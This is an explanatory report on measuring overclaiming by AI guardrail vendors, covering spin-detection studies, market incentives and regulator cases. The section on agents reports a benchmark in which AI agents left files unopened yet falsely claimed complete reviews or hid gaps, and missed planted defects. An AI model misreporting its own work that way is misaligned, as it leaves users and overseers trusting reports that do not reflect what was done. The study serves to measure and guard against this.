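Bold wording can come from strong results or from the writer's style. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) separates the two by holding the results fixed and varying the writing. One model extracts the methods and results from a paper, and another uses them to write 30 new abstracts, each in the style of a different persona, from a sleep-deprived PhD student to famous researchers. A judge model then compares abstracts in pairs and picks the one with the stronger claims.

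The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula, turns these wins and losses into scores. If two writers have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability a / (a + b), and a writer's score is the logarithm of their strength. An abstract that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. The real abstract's score comes from comparisons with all 30 invented ones.

Qiu and colleagues had a model compare pairs of abstracts from 8,485 conference submissions and pick the one with the stronger claims, which took 254,550 comparisons. They also asked people with computer science degrees to judge 69 of the pairs, and the majority agreed with the model on 88.4% of them. As a simpler alternative, the researchers gave a model each abstract with the paper's methods and results and asked it to rate the overclaiming from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 2 or 3, so they barely distinguished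 one paper from another. A survey team that asks a model for a single overclaiming score can expect the same problem.

For Mossgate, a language model would write 30 landing pages from the same evaluation report, each as a different persona. A cautious persona might produce "flagged 96% of hidden instructions in English emails", and a bold one "puts an end to hijacked payments". The real page's position in this range would show how much of its force comes from the writing rather than the evaluation results.

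The score can't show whether the page is true. All 30 versions start from the same report, so the score stays the same if the vendor invented the results or left out the bad ones. A false figure in a dry sentence may also score low. Nor does the score show where strong writing becomes an overclaim. A vendor with proof that its tool "cannot" make payments may score higher than a competitor with more cautious wording and still be right. The method is therefore most useful for comparing versions of a page when the evidence hasn't changed.

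Rhetorical scores rose sharply after 2023, and Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools. They sorted submissions from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by score. Estimated AI use was 20.9% in the group with the strongest rhetoric and 9.0% in the group with the weakest. Two thirds of the personas also used stronger rhetoric than the human authors. A vendor that has a model draft its README may therefore publish bolder claims than its engineers would have written.

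### Matching what was promised with what was tested

Medical researchers sometimes engage in outcome switching, where they name one primary outcome in advance and report another. To detect it, a coder has to recognise when two descriptions mean the same thing. Researchers who planned to measure HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar, and reported "glycaemic control" kept to their plan, but those who planned to measure blood pressure and reported only systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, switched outcomes. A coder checking guardrail documentation faces the same problem when developers promise protection for "documents" in the threat model and the evaluation report covers "attachments".

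Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested this step on 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes. Their best system took a majority vote of three models. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | System said "match" | System said "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Real match | 424 | 111 |
| No real match | 135 | 1,826 |

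The system's precision is 424 out of 559, or 0.758. Its recall, the equivalent of a guardrail's detection rate, is 424 out of 535, or 0.793. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 0.78. It is never higher than the ordinary average of precision and recall, and it falls towards the lower of the two when they are far apart. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the average would be 0.55 but F1 only 0.18. F1 also leaves out the 1,826 pairs that the system correctly rejected. This matters because a program that always answered "no match" would be right 79% of the time but have an F1 of zero.

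F1 counts false matches and missed matches equally, but a coder might not. The system missed 111 real matches, about one in five, and each miss could lead to a false accusation that a trial had switched outcomes.

Earlier researchers reported higher F1 scores, 0.87 to 0.90, after training versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on labelled pairs. Their data included duplicate pairs, which made the task easier, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Ajdovec and colleagues used only 300 labelled pairs to develop their system and did no further training. Their models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, because they had to fit on one graphics card, and the work dates from the academic year 2024/25. Their F1 of 0.78 therefore doesn't show what current frontier models can do.

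Telling the models that a reported outcome must include every part of the planned one raised one model's F1 from 0.72 to 0.75, but another model applied the rule so strictly that its recall fell from 0.58 to 0.33. A survey team should therefore retest each model after any change to the codebook.

The researchers also asked the models to explain their verdicts. More than half of the explanations were valuable, but about one in ten contained hallucinations. The models wrote the explanations after giving their verdicts, so even a plausible explanation may not give the real reason for a verdict. Coders should check the passages that a model cites instead of relying on the model's description of them.

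### Recognising spin without resisting it

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on the 30 pairs of abstracts from the SPIIN trial. Each pair describes one cancer trial, once with spin and once without. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time.

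The models then rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians in the original trial. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians, including those that were good at detecting it. A model could therefore correctly label Mossgate's page as exaggerated and still overrate the product.

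Some of that difference may come from how the researchers rewrote the abstracts. In the example Yun and colleagues print, the version without spin states outright that the new treatment was no better and adds death rates that the original left out. But the clinicians read the same versions, so comparing them with the models is still fair.

The models also carried spin into their summaries. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, then had three models rate the treatments from those summaries. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No people rated the summaries, so the effect on human readers is unknown. Summaries can also introduce new overclaims. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts. Three of the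 ten models tested overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when asked to be accurate. Coders should therefore work from the vendor's original text rather than a model's summary.

Asking the models to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the effect from 3.38 points to 1.14. This worked less well on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. The models' average accuracy at detecting spin was also lower on that set, at 60%.

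Clearer instructions may help with detection. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. On the SPIIN abstracts, the model caught every case of spin and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean versions. It then flagged 45% of 663 psychiatric abstracts. If its error rates were the same there, about 39% of those abstracts actually contained spin. The error rates may well have been higher, because researchers had made the clean test abstracts by removing spin, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the abstracts with spin.

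In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a trial had met its primary outcome, first showing it only the conclusions and then the whole abstract. Spin can mislead models, so if the model answered yes and then no, the conclusions were probably misleading. Among 104 trials that had missed their primary outcome, the method flagged ten. Eight had questionable conclusions, such as leaving out the primary outcome, and two were false alarms. If spin is anywhere near as common in these trials as in earlier surveys, the method misses most of it. It would still be an easy extra check on a guardrail's claims. A model could answer "How many attacks on web pages does this tool catch?" from the landing page alone, then again from the evaluation report.

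Newer models are good at following plainly stated results. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 250 trials that Koechli and colleagues used. Given the title and abstract, the models were right about the primary outcome 96% to 97% of the time. When Windisch reversed the reported result, the models followed the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases. But they did better than chance when they saw only the article's identification number, so they may have remembered some of the trials. A survey team should hide product names from the model for the same reason it hides them from human coders.

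Windisch didn't test whether spin changes a model's assessment of a treatment. The closest recent studies suggest that confident wording still sways models. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI reviewers preferred versions of a paper written in confident language, and the rewording often reversed their decision to accept or reject it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that three reasoning models adopted a wrong answer 10 to 27 percentage points more often after a bare assertion than after fabricated evidence. This is a concern when using models to code landing pages, which are full of bare assertions.

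Giving the model access to the evidence doesn't fully solve this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that confirmed for itself that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still marked the run as a failure because of a false note from a supposed expert. A model should therefore not see anyone else's verdict before it gives its own.

### Agents that overstate their own reading

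An AI agent could carry out the whole survey, opening each vendor's documents and filling in the form. The survey would then depend on the agent's account of what it had read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested such accounts with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a short report. The study covered 1,140 runs across 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. All the files for each task fitted within the models' memory limits.

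The researchers compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, but agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

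The false claims hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but they had warned the user.

Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but the number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183, so a user would still be better off with the helpers.

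These rates don't apply to all agent work. The researchers used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

An agent writing a vendor's documentation could state that the tool passed tests on all 12 integrations after testing only nine, even though nobody at the company intended to overclaim. A similar error could occur in an audit if the agent enters "none found" for a limitation that is disclosed in a file it never opened. The survey would then wrongly record that the vendor had not disclosed the limitation.

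Survey teams can guard against this by having separate software log every page that reaches the agent, and by rejecting any report of "none found" that the log doesn't support. They can also plant a few known limitations in copies of the documents and count how many the agent reports. Agents in OverclaimBench failed to report 17% of the defects even when they had fully read the evidence for them. In a mathematics task, some described a faulty step as if it were correct. An agent could similarly read that a tool "flags" an action and record that it "blocks" it, so coders should require exact quotations.

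### Dividing the work

Language models are most useful for searching and for checks with a clear answer. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether numbers in AI-written papers could be traced to the underlying results. In a held-out test, a language model recognised 97% of the traceable claims, while a strict checker that matched exact terms recognised 54%. When both accepted a claim, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. But the model's agreement with human labels was only moderate (kappa 0.55), compared with 0.89 and 0.96 between the two human annotators. Figures that both programs accept therefore need only occasional checks, and people should examine the rest. The occasional checks are still needed because a pass is not proof, as with the programs that compare descriptions with code.

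| Task | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | List every claim word for word | Check a sample of pages for missed claims |
| Find evidence | Search separately for support and for limits | Open the cited passages; confirm each "none found" |
| Trace figures | Match each number to the evaluation report | Examine any number that the two programs don't both accept |
| Judge the wording | Flag likely overclaims, with product names hidden | Two coders decide independently |
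| Explain | Point to the relevant passages | Write the published reason |

People should judge the claims without knowing what the model decided. A team can give them the flagged claims mixed with a random sample of the ones the model passed. The team can also use that sample to estimate how many overclaims the model misses, which it can't do from the flagged claims alone.

Suppose a survey covers 1,000 claims about the 40 products, and the model flags 300. Coders read all 300, plus 100 of the 700 it didn't flag. They confirm 200 overclaims among the flagged claims and five among the 100 others. At that rate, the model missed about 35 overclaims in the 700, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 78. The estimated total is therefore about 235 overclaims, with a range of 215 to 278, and the coders read 400 claims instead of 1,000.

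## Why vendors overclaim and what restrains them

As an example with invented figures, suppose the vendor of a fictional tool, Mossgate, expects the headline "Mossgate stops prompt injection" to earn $2 million more profit than an accurate headline would. There is a 5% chance that someone will expose the overclaim, which would cost the vendor $20 million in refunds, legal fees and lost customers. The expected cost is $1 million, so the vendor still gains $1 million on average by overclaiming.

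An overclaim pays whenever

G > p × L

where G is the extra profit, p is the probability of exposure and L is the loss that follows. Mossgate's vendor would break even if p rose to 10% or L to $40 million. Surveys and independent tests raise p, because they make exposure more likely. Fines and lawsuits raise L.

Small companies are harder to deter. If the vendor is worth $5 million, its owners can't lose more than that, so the expected cost falls to $250,000, and p would have to reach 40% before the accurate headline became the better choice. The people who chose the headline may also have left before anyone exposes it. In *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, Mindgard counts hundreds of guardrails on the market and notes that some vendors have already sold for substantial sums. Founders who sell within a year keep the profit from an exaggerated headline and leave the risk to the new owner.

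Vendors don't have to calculate the gain from overclaiming for it to matter. A vendor who exaggerates out of enthusiasm wins the same extra sales as one who does it deliberately, and competitors are likely to copy whichever phrasing sells.

### Buyers who can't tell good tools from bad ones

The economist George Akerlof described a related problem with bad used cars in *The Market for “Lemons”* (1970), and his argument also applies to guardrails. Suppose half the guardrails on sale are good and half are weak. A good one is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs $70,000 to supply. A weak one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $60,000. At that price the good vendors lose money and drop out, buyers realise that only weak guardrails are left, and the price falls to $20,000 or less. No good guardrails are sold, even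 though a sale at $85,000 would benefit both buyer and vendor.

Publishing an honest detection rate doesn't help vendors of good tools if vendors of weak tools can claim the same rate. Overclaiming therefore harms honest competitors as well as buyers.

Unlike Akerlof's car dealers, who know which cars are bad, a guardrail vendor may not know how good its own product is, especially if it has tested only on old public prompts. Some of the worst overclaims may therefore be sincere.

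In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson asked who pays when protection fails. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks. A guardrail vendor is often in the same position as the British banks. When Mossgate misses an attack, the buyer loses money or files, and the vendor still collects its subscription fee.

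In theory, buyers could protect themselves by assuming that vendors who don't publish their test results have bad ones. The vendor of the best guardrail publishes, so buyers assume that every silent vendor has something worse. The second-best vendor then publishes too, to avoid being taken for average, and this continues until only the worst vendor has a reason to stay silent.

People don't reliably reason this way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player knew a secret number and could reveal or withhold it. The other player guessed the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. Players mostly withheld low numbers, and many guessers weren't suspicious enough of withheld numbers unless they received repeated feedback. Guardrail buyers rarely get that feedback, because a missed attack may go unnoticed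 for months.

Vendors may also stay silent for innocent reasons, such as fear of helping attackers. And readers can't use silence to identify the worst vendors if nearly all of them are silent, as in the AI Agent Index, where more than half the safety entries were blank. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a similar result from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the average score was 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data.

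### Does commercial money lead to spin?

If profit explains overclaiming, industry-funded research should contain more spin than other research. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found no clear difference. Industry-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to contain spin, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34. If 30% of other studies had spin, the rate in industry-funded ones could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 40%, which rules out a doubling but not a modest effect.

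Both groups in the comparison also have motives. University researchers want publications, grants and press coverage, and a disappointing result threatens all of them. The only factor that several of the reviewed studies linked to spin was a nonsignificant primary outcome, which can disappoint any author, regardless of who funds the work.

Commercial pressure is sometimes visible in a company's own documents. The review describes an email found in a study of internal drug company documents. Its subject line was "spinning Serpell", a reference to the lead investigator of a trial, and the sender asked how to make a comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

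The evidence from marketing is different. *Press Releases Issued by Supplements Industry Organisations and Non-Industry Organisations* (Wang, Gamble and colleagues, 2014) examined 47 press releases in which three dietary supplement trade groups responded to 46 clinical studies. It compared these with 91 news stories and press releases about the same studies from news agencies, journals and US health institutes. Some documents discussed more than one study, so there were 53 industry responses and 92 others.

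| | Industry responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Any spin | 100% | 55% |
| Exaggerated a benefit | 30% | 41% |
| Dismissed or played down an unwelcome result | 75% | 23% |
| Supported taking the supplement | 96% | 27% |

Overall, the trade groups didn't exaggerate benefits more often than the other sources, mainly because only eight of their 53 responses concerned studies that had found a benefit. In those eight, they did exaggerate more. They mostly used spin to attack unfavourable findings. When a study had reported harm, 13 of the 14 industry responses still supported taking the supplement. The trade groups gave a numerical result in seven of the eight responses to favourable studies, but in only three of the other 45.

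The gap is too large to dismiss, though the study has weaknesses. The two reviewers knew who had written each document, because removing the signs of authorship would have meant rewriting the text. They measured their agreement on only ten documents (kappa 0.64), and one trade group had issued 39 of the 47 press releases.

Journal articles and marketing may differ because of who checks them. Peer reviewers and editors can object to an inflated conclusion whether a company or a university paid for the study, and readers can find the results a few pages away. A trade group's press release faces no such check. Another possible reason is that scientists who run an industry-funded trial want other scientists to respect it, while a trade group exists to promote its members' products. The review of journal articles excluded studies of press releases, so neither piece of research can show which explanation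 matters more.

A guardrail's landing page resembles the press releases more than the journal articles. But the trade groups were mostly responding to other people's research, so the closest equivalent is what a vendor publishes after doing badly in an outside test. A survey team should save those replies along with the landing pages and check whether each objection is fair. It should also look at trade news, because Wang and colleagues found 148 stories on just six supplement trade websites that cited or copied the industry press releases.

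### Seals that attract the wrong sites

A seal of approval can worsen the lemons problem instead of solving it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, with sites it hadn't certified. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people it ought to keep out. TRUSTe issued seals without much checking whether sites deserved trust. Dubious sites gained a lot from a seal, while famous shops gained little because customers already trusted them. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so the fact that simple hobby pages rarely seek certificates doesn't fully explain it.

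The same could happen with guardrails. If a certifier approves any vendor who fills in a questionnaire, the vendors with the weakest test results have the most to gain from applying. A seal helps buyers only if a bad product is much less likely to earn it than a good one.

### Critics with something to sell

Rivals have a strong motive to expose overclaims, and their criticism can be useful. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, criticises vendors who claim to detect 95% to 98% of attacks or more. It says that vendors often supply the benchmark for a customer's trial, and that customers who try to design their own tests end up asking the vendor how to do it. This plausibly explains how a buyer could run a trial and still learn little.

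Mindgard's own evidence is thin. It reports that its work for customers has yet to turn up a guardrail that attackers can't get past, but it doesn't give the number of products, the number of attempts or the share that succeeded. Even a guardrail that stopped 999 of 1,000 attacks would count as one that attackers can get past. Mindgard adds that several customers came to it after finding a large gap between claimed and real detection rates, but customers who were happy with their guardrails had less reason to contact it. Mindgard's first recommendation in the article is that buyers hire independent testers.

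Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) also mixes sound advice with promotion. Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protection, argues that covering every category on a public list of AI risks doesn't show that a particular customer's system is secure. It advises buyers to prefer a vendor who starts by asking what their agent can do and which data it can see. Gray Swan also mocks vendors who frighten customers and then produce an "antidote", but later uses the same word for its own products and services. To support them, it cites its network of more than 15,000 people who try to break AI models, but gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

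A critic with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and a rival who publishes a repeatable method helps buyers whatever the motive. The academic comparison of prompt-injection detectors found that one tool's score depended heavily on the benchmark, which supports Mindgard's main complaint. Coders should apply the same evidence grades to critics as to vendors and record what each critic sells. They should do the same for the makers of Gate AI, who compared their own detector with its competitors.

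### What regulators have alleged and settled

In a lawsuit or complaint, a government agency alleges that a company broke the law. The company may then settle without a trial. Only a court or tribunal that weighs the evidence can make a finding. No court or tribunal has found that the company's safety or accuracy claims were false in any of the cases below, and none of the cases concerns a guardrail against prompt injection.

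| Company and product | Claim | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98.3% accurate | Far less accurate on ordinary text | Settled with the FTC, 2025 |
| Evolv, a weapons scanner | Detects all weapons; "fully independent" testing | Missed weapons; influenced the test | Settled with the FTC, 2024 |
| Pieces Technologies, an AI that summarises patients' records | Less than one severe error per 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate" | Settled with Texas, 2024 |
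| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Safe, including for teenagers | Exposes users to serious harm | Lawsuits filed in 2026 |

Workado's product is the closest to a guardrail because it classifies text into two groups. The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), that the company had not built, trained or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly to marketers and advertised that it had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. The 98.3% figure came from the students' results on academic text.

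The students had also published the model's results on other kinds of text. On a mix of human and AI writing from outside academia, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The advertised accuracy was therefore at least 24 points too high for the text most customers would submit.

The FTC's publicity widened that gap. Its announcement of the proposed settlement misreported the product's 53.2% detection rate on general text as 53% accuracy, and an official called the product no better than a coin toss. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. Coders should therefore work from the complaint and its sources rather than from a press release.

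The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its detector's effectiveness when it makes the claim. This matches the rule for coding overclaims, under which a later test can't justify a statement that was unsupported when it was made. Workado must also keep its evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance. The announced terms include no payment. Each violation of the order could bring a penalty of up to $53,088, so reaching the $20 million loss in Mossgate's example would take at least 377 violations.

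The FTC's case against Evolv, which sells weapons scanners, illustrates how a vendor can make two claims look good at different sensitivity settings without being able to meet both at the same setting. Evolv advertised that its scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. Staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the complaint gives a resulting false alarm rate of 50%.

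The FTC also challenged the evidence behind the claims. Evolv had advertised a report by a sports safety centre as the work of a "fully independent" third party. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. On the evidence scale proposed earlier, a coder might have given the report an A for outside testing, although it deserved a much lower grade if the allegations are true.

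Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires it to have reliable evidence for future claims about detection, false alarms and test results. The order also allowed some schools to cancel their contracts, but not those that had piloted the scanner for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had been able to judge it for themselves.

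Schools that cancelled would owe no future fees but would get no refund. As Ferguson explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the part of the law the FTC used here allows orders about future conduct but not repayment for past conduct. Under it, a company caught for the first time can keep what it has already earned.

In the Texas case, the state Attorney General objected to a much bolder claim. Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. To support that figure at 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

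According to Healthcare Dive, the company says it selects random summaries, has an AI flag any that may contain a severe error, and has a doctor review those. An error rate calculated from these reviews would leave out every severe error the AI failed to flag. If the AI flagged only half of the severe errors, the true rate would be twice the measured one.

The state's press release said that the investigation had found deceptive claims. But according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state called the error rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims "may have violated" its consumer protection law. Speaking to the HIPAA Journal, Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by the error rate and said the press release misrepresented the agreement.

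The cases against OpenAI are newer and could be much larger. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, and the first footnote of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page on ChatGPT's parental controls, so product documentation can become evidence in court. Among other things, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit.

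Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are "industry-leading" and that no system can be perfect. A coder would mark the "industry-leading" claim as unverified unless OpenAI published a comparison with other companies' products.

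Two more states took action against OpenAI on 17 November. California's attorney general accused the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) announced a $2.035 billion action by Oregon, which alleged that the company had lied to parents about safety.

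These are all still allegations, although the Arizona Attorney General's Office presented the deception as fact in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. A company's estimate of L can change even if a case is unproven. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the October suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

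### Which incentive each remedy changes

Reproducibility rules mainly make overclaims more likely to be exposed. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require papers about advanced models to list every safety claim they make. For each claim, researchers would state what they tested and under which conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure: publish the test material, show it to a confidential panel, or keep it secret and weaken the claim to match. A claim that nobody outside can check could appear as background but couldn't be used to justify releasing a model.

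The confidential panel would suit guardrails well, because a vendor who publishes all its test attacks helps rivals train for the test and helps attackers practise. Keeping the material secret also reduces G, the profit from a claim, because the vendor can't publicise the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented submission in which 90 days of operation without a serious incident counts only as context. A claim like "unbroken since launch" would also count only as context.

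The proposal would introduce a checklist in the first year, try the panel on at most five papers in the second, and add penalties in the third, ranging from a request for revision to rejection. One objection is that companies will publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show evidence even in confidence. This reply works better for AI laboratories than for guardrail vendors, whose buyers read landing pages rather than conference papers. The list would affect most vendors only if a large customer or an online marketplace also required it.

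Audits also raise p, and they can cover material that outsiders otherwise never see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use confidential information to check leading AI developers' claims. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out any significant deception. They acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. They also want audit conclusions to expire when the system changes, so that a certificate for an old version isn't applied to a new one.

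The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. Anderson described the same problem in security certification, where vendors looked for the most lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that prevent such shopping, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. Without such safeguards, an audit could become as unreliable as a TRUSTe seal, or the company being audited could help edit the results, as Evolv allegedly did. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, and of the AI Underwriting Company. Both companies could gain business from the plan.

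A preregistered test prevents one way of inflating a claim, which is to run several tests and report only the best result. Before testing, the vendor publishes the type of attack, the threshold and the main measure, and promises to report the result whatever it is. Suppose Mossgate truly catches 90% of attacks and its vendor runs ten tests of 50 attacks each. By luck alone, the best of the ten will usually show a rate of 96% or more. If the vendor has to name in advance which test counts, it can't choose the best one afterwards.

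Preregistration doesn't control what the vendor writes afterward. The trials in Boutron's 2010 study had all clearly named their primary outcomes, yet most of the abstracts still had spin in their conclusions. Naming the outcome made the spin easy to detect, but this raises the chance of being caught only if somebody checks the conclusions against the named outcome.

Purchasing contracts can reduce G directly. Suppose Mossgate's contract promises customers a full refund if, in an independent test on their own mail, the guardrail can't catch at least 90% of attacks while flagging no more than 2% of ordinary messages. If half the customers run the test and Mossgate fails it, Mossgate earns $1 million from the overclaim instead of $2 million. The expected cost of exposure is also $1 million, so it no longer gains by exaggerating. Its sales team would then have a reason to ask the engineers for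 the real figure.

Large buyers can insist on such terms more easily than small ones and can pay for better tests. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, which would help smaller customers if vendors then published the results. A contract should also name who designs the test. Otherwise the buyer may turn to the vendor for advice, as Mindgard warns.

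Liability raises L, but a large L does little to deter a company that can't pay it. At a 5% chance of exposure, Mossgate's vendor would have to face a loss of more than $40 million for the overclaim to be unprofitable, and a company worth $5 million would close rather than pay that. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to inspect the product before setting a price. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require AI companies to hold explicit insurance for AI risks when they sell to the public sector.

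A vendor's incentives also depend on what it is liable for. A vendor that must pay for every missed attack has a reason to build a better guardrail or leave the market, but if it is liable only for false advertising, it can avoid paying by advertising less.

### When penalties make claims vaguer

The order against Workado bans unsupported claims about effectiveness, so the easiest way to comply is to stop giving numbers. A vendor might replace "98% accurate" with "trusted protection", which is much harder to disprove. LexisNexis similarly replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy". The new word is less false, but a lawyer can learn almost nothing from it about how often to check the citations.

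Penalties can also discourage testing. The FTC could show that 98.3% was misleading because the Norwegian students had published their weaker results. If the students had kept those results private, the agency would have had to run its own tests or drop the case. A vendor's lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safest not to write an evaluation report, and honest vendors with mediocre results would have as much reason to follow that advice as dishonest ones. Some might underclaim, and buyers would pass over tools that could have protected them.

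The Texas settlement is better designed in this respect because buyers still get a number, along with some help in judging it. According to Kelley Drye, Pieces may keep advertising its metrics if it clearly explains what they mean or has an outside auditor substantiate them.

Regulators could go further and protect vendors from being punished for accurate but unflattering results they publish. Without waiting for a new law, buyers can ask every bidder for the detection rate, the false positive rate, the version and the test material. If a bidder leaves one out, the buyer can score the missing answer as equal to the worst one from any other bidder, so that withholding a result never scores better than disclosing an average one.
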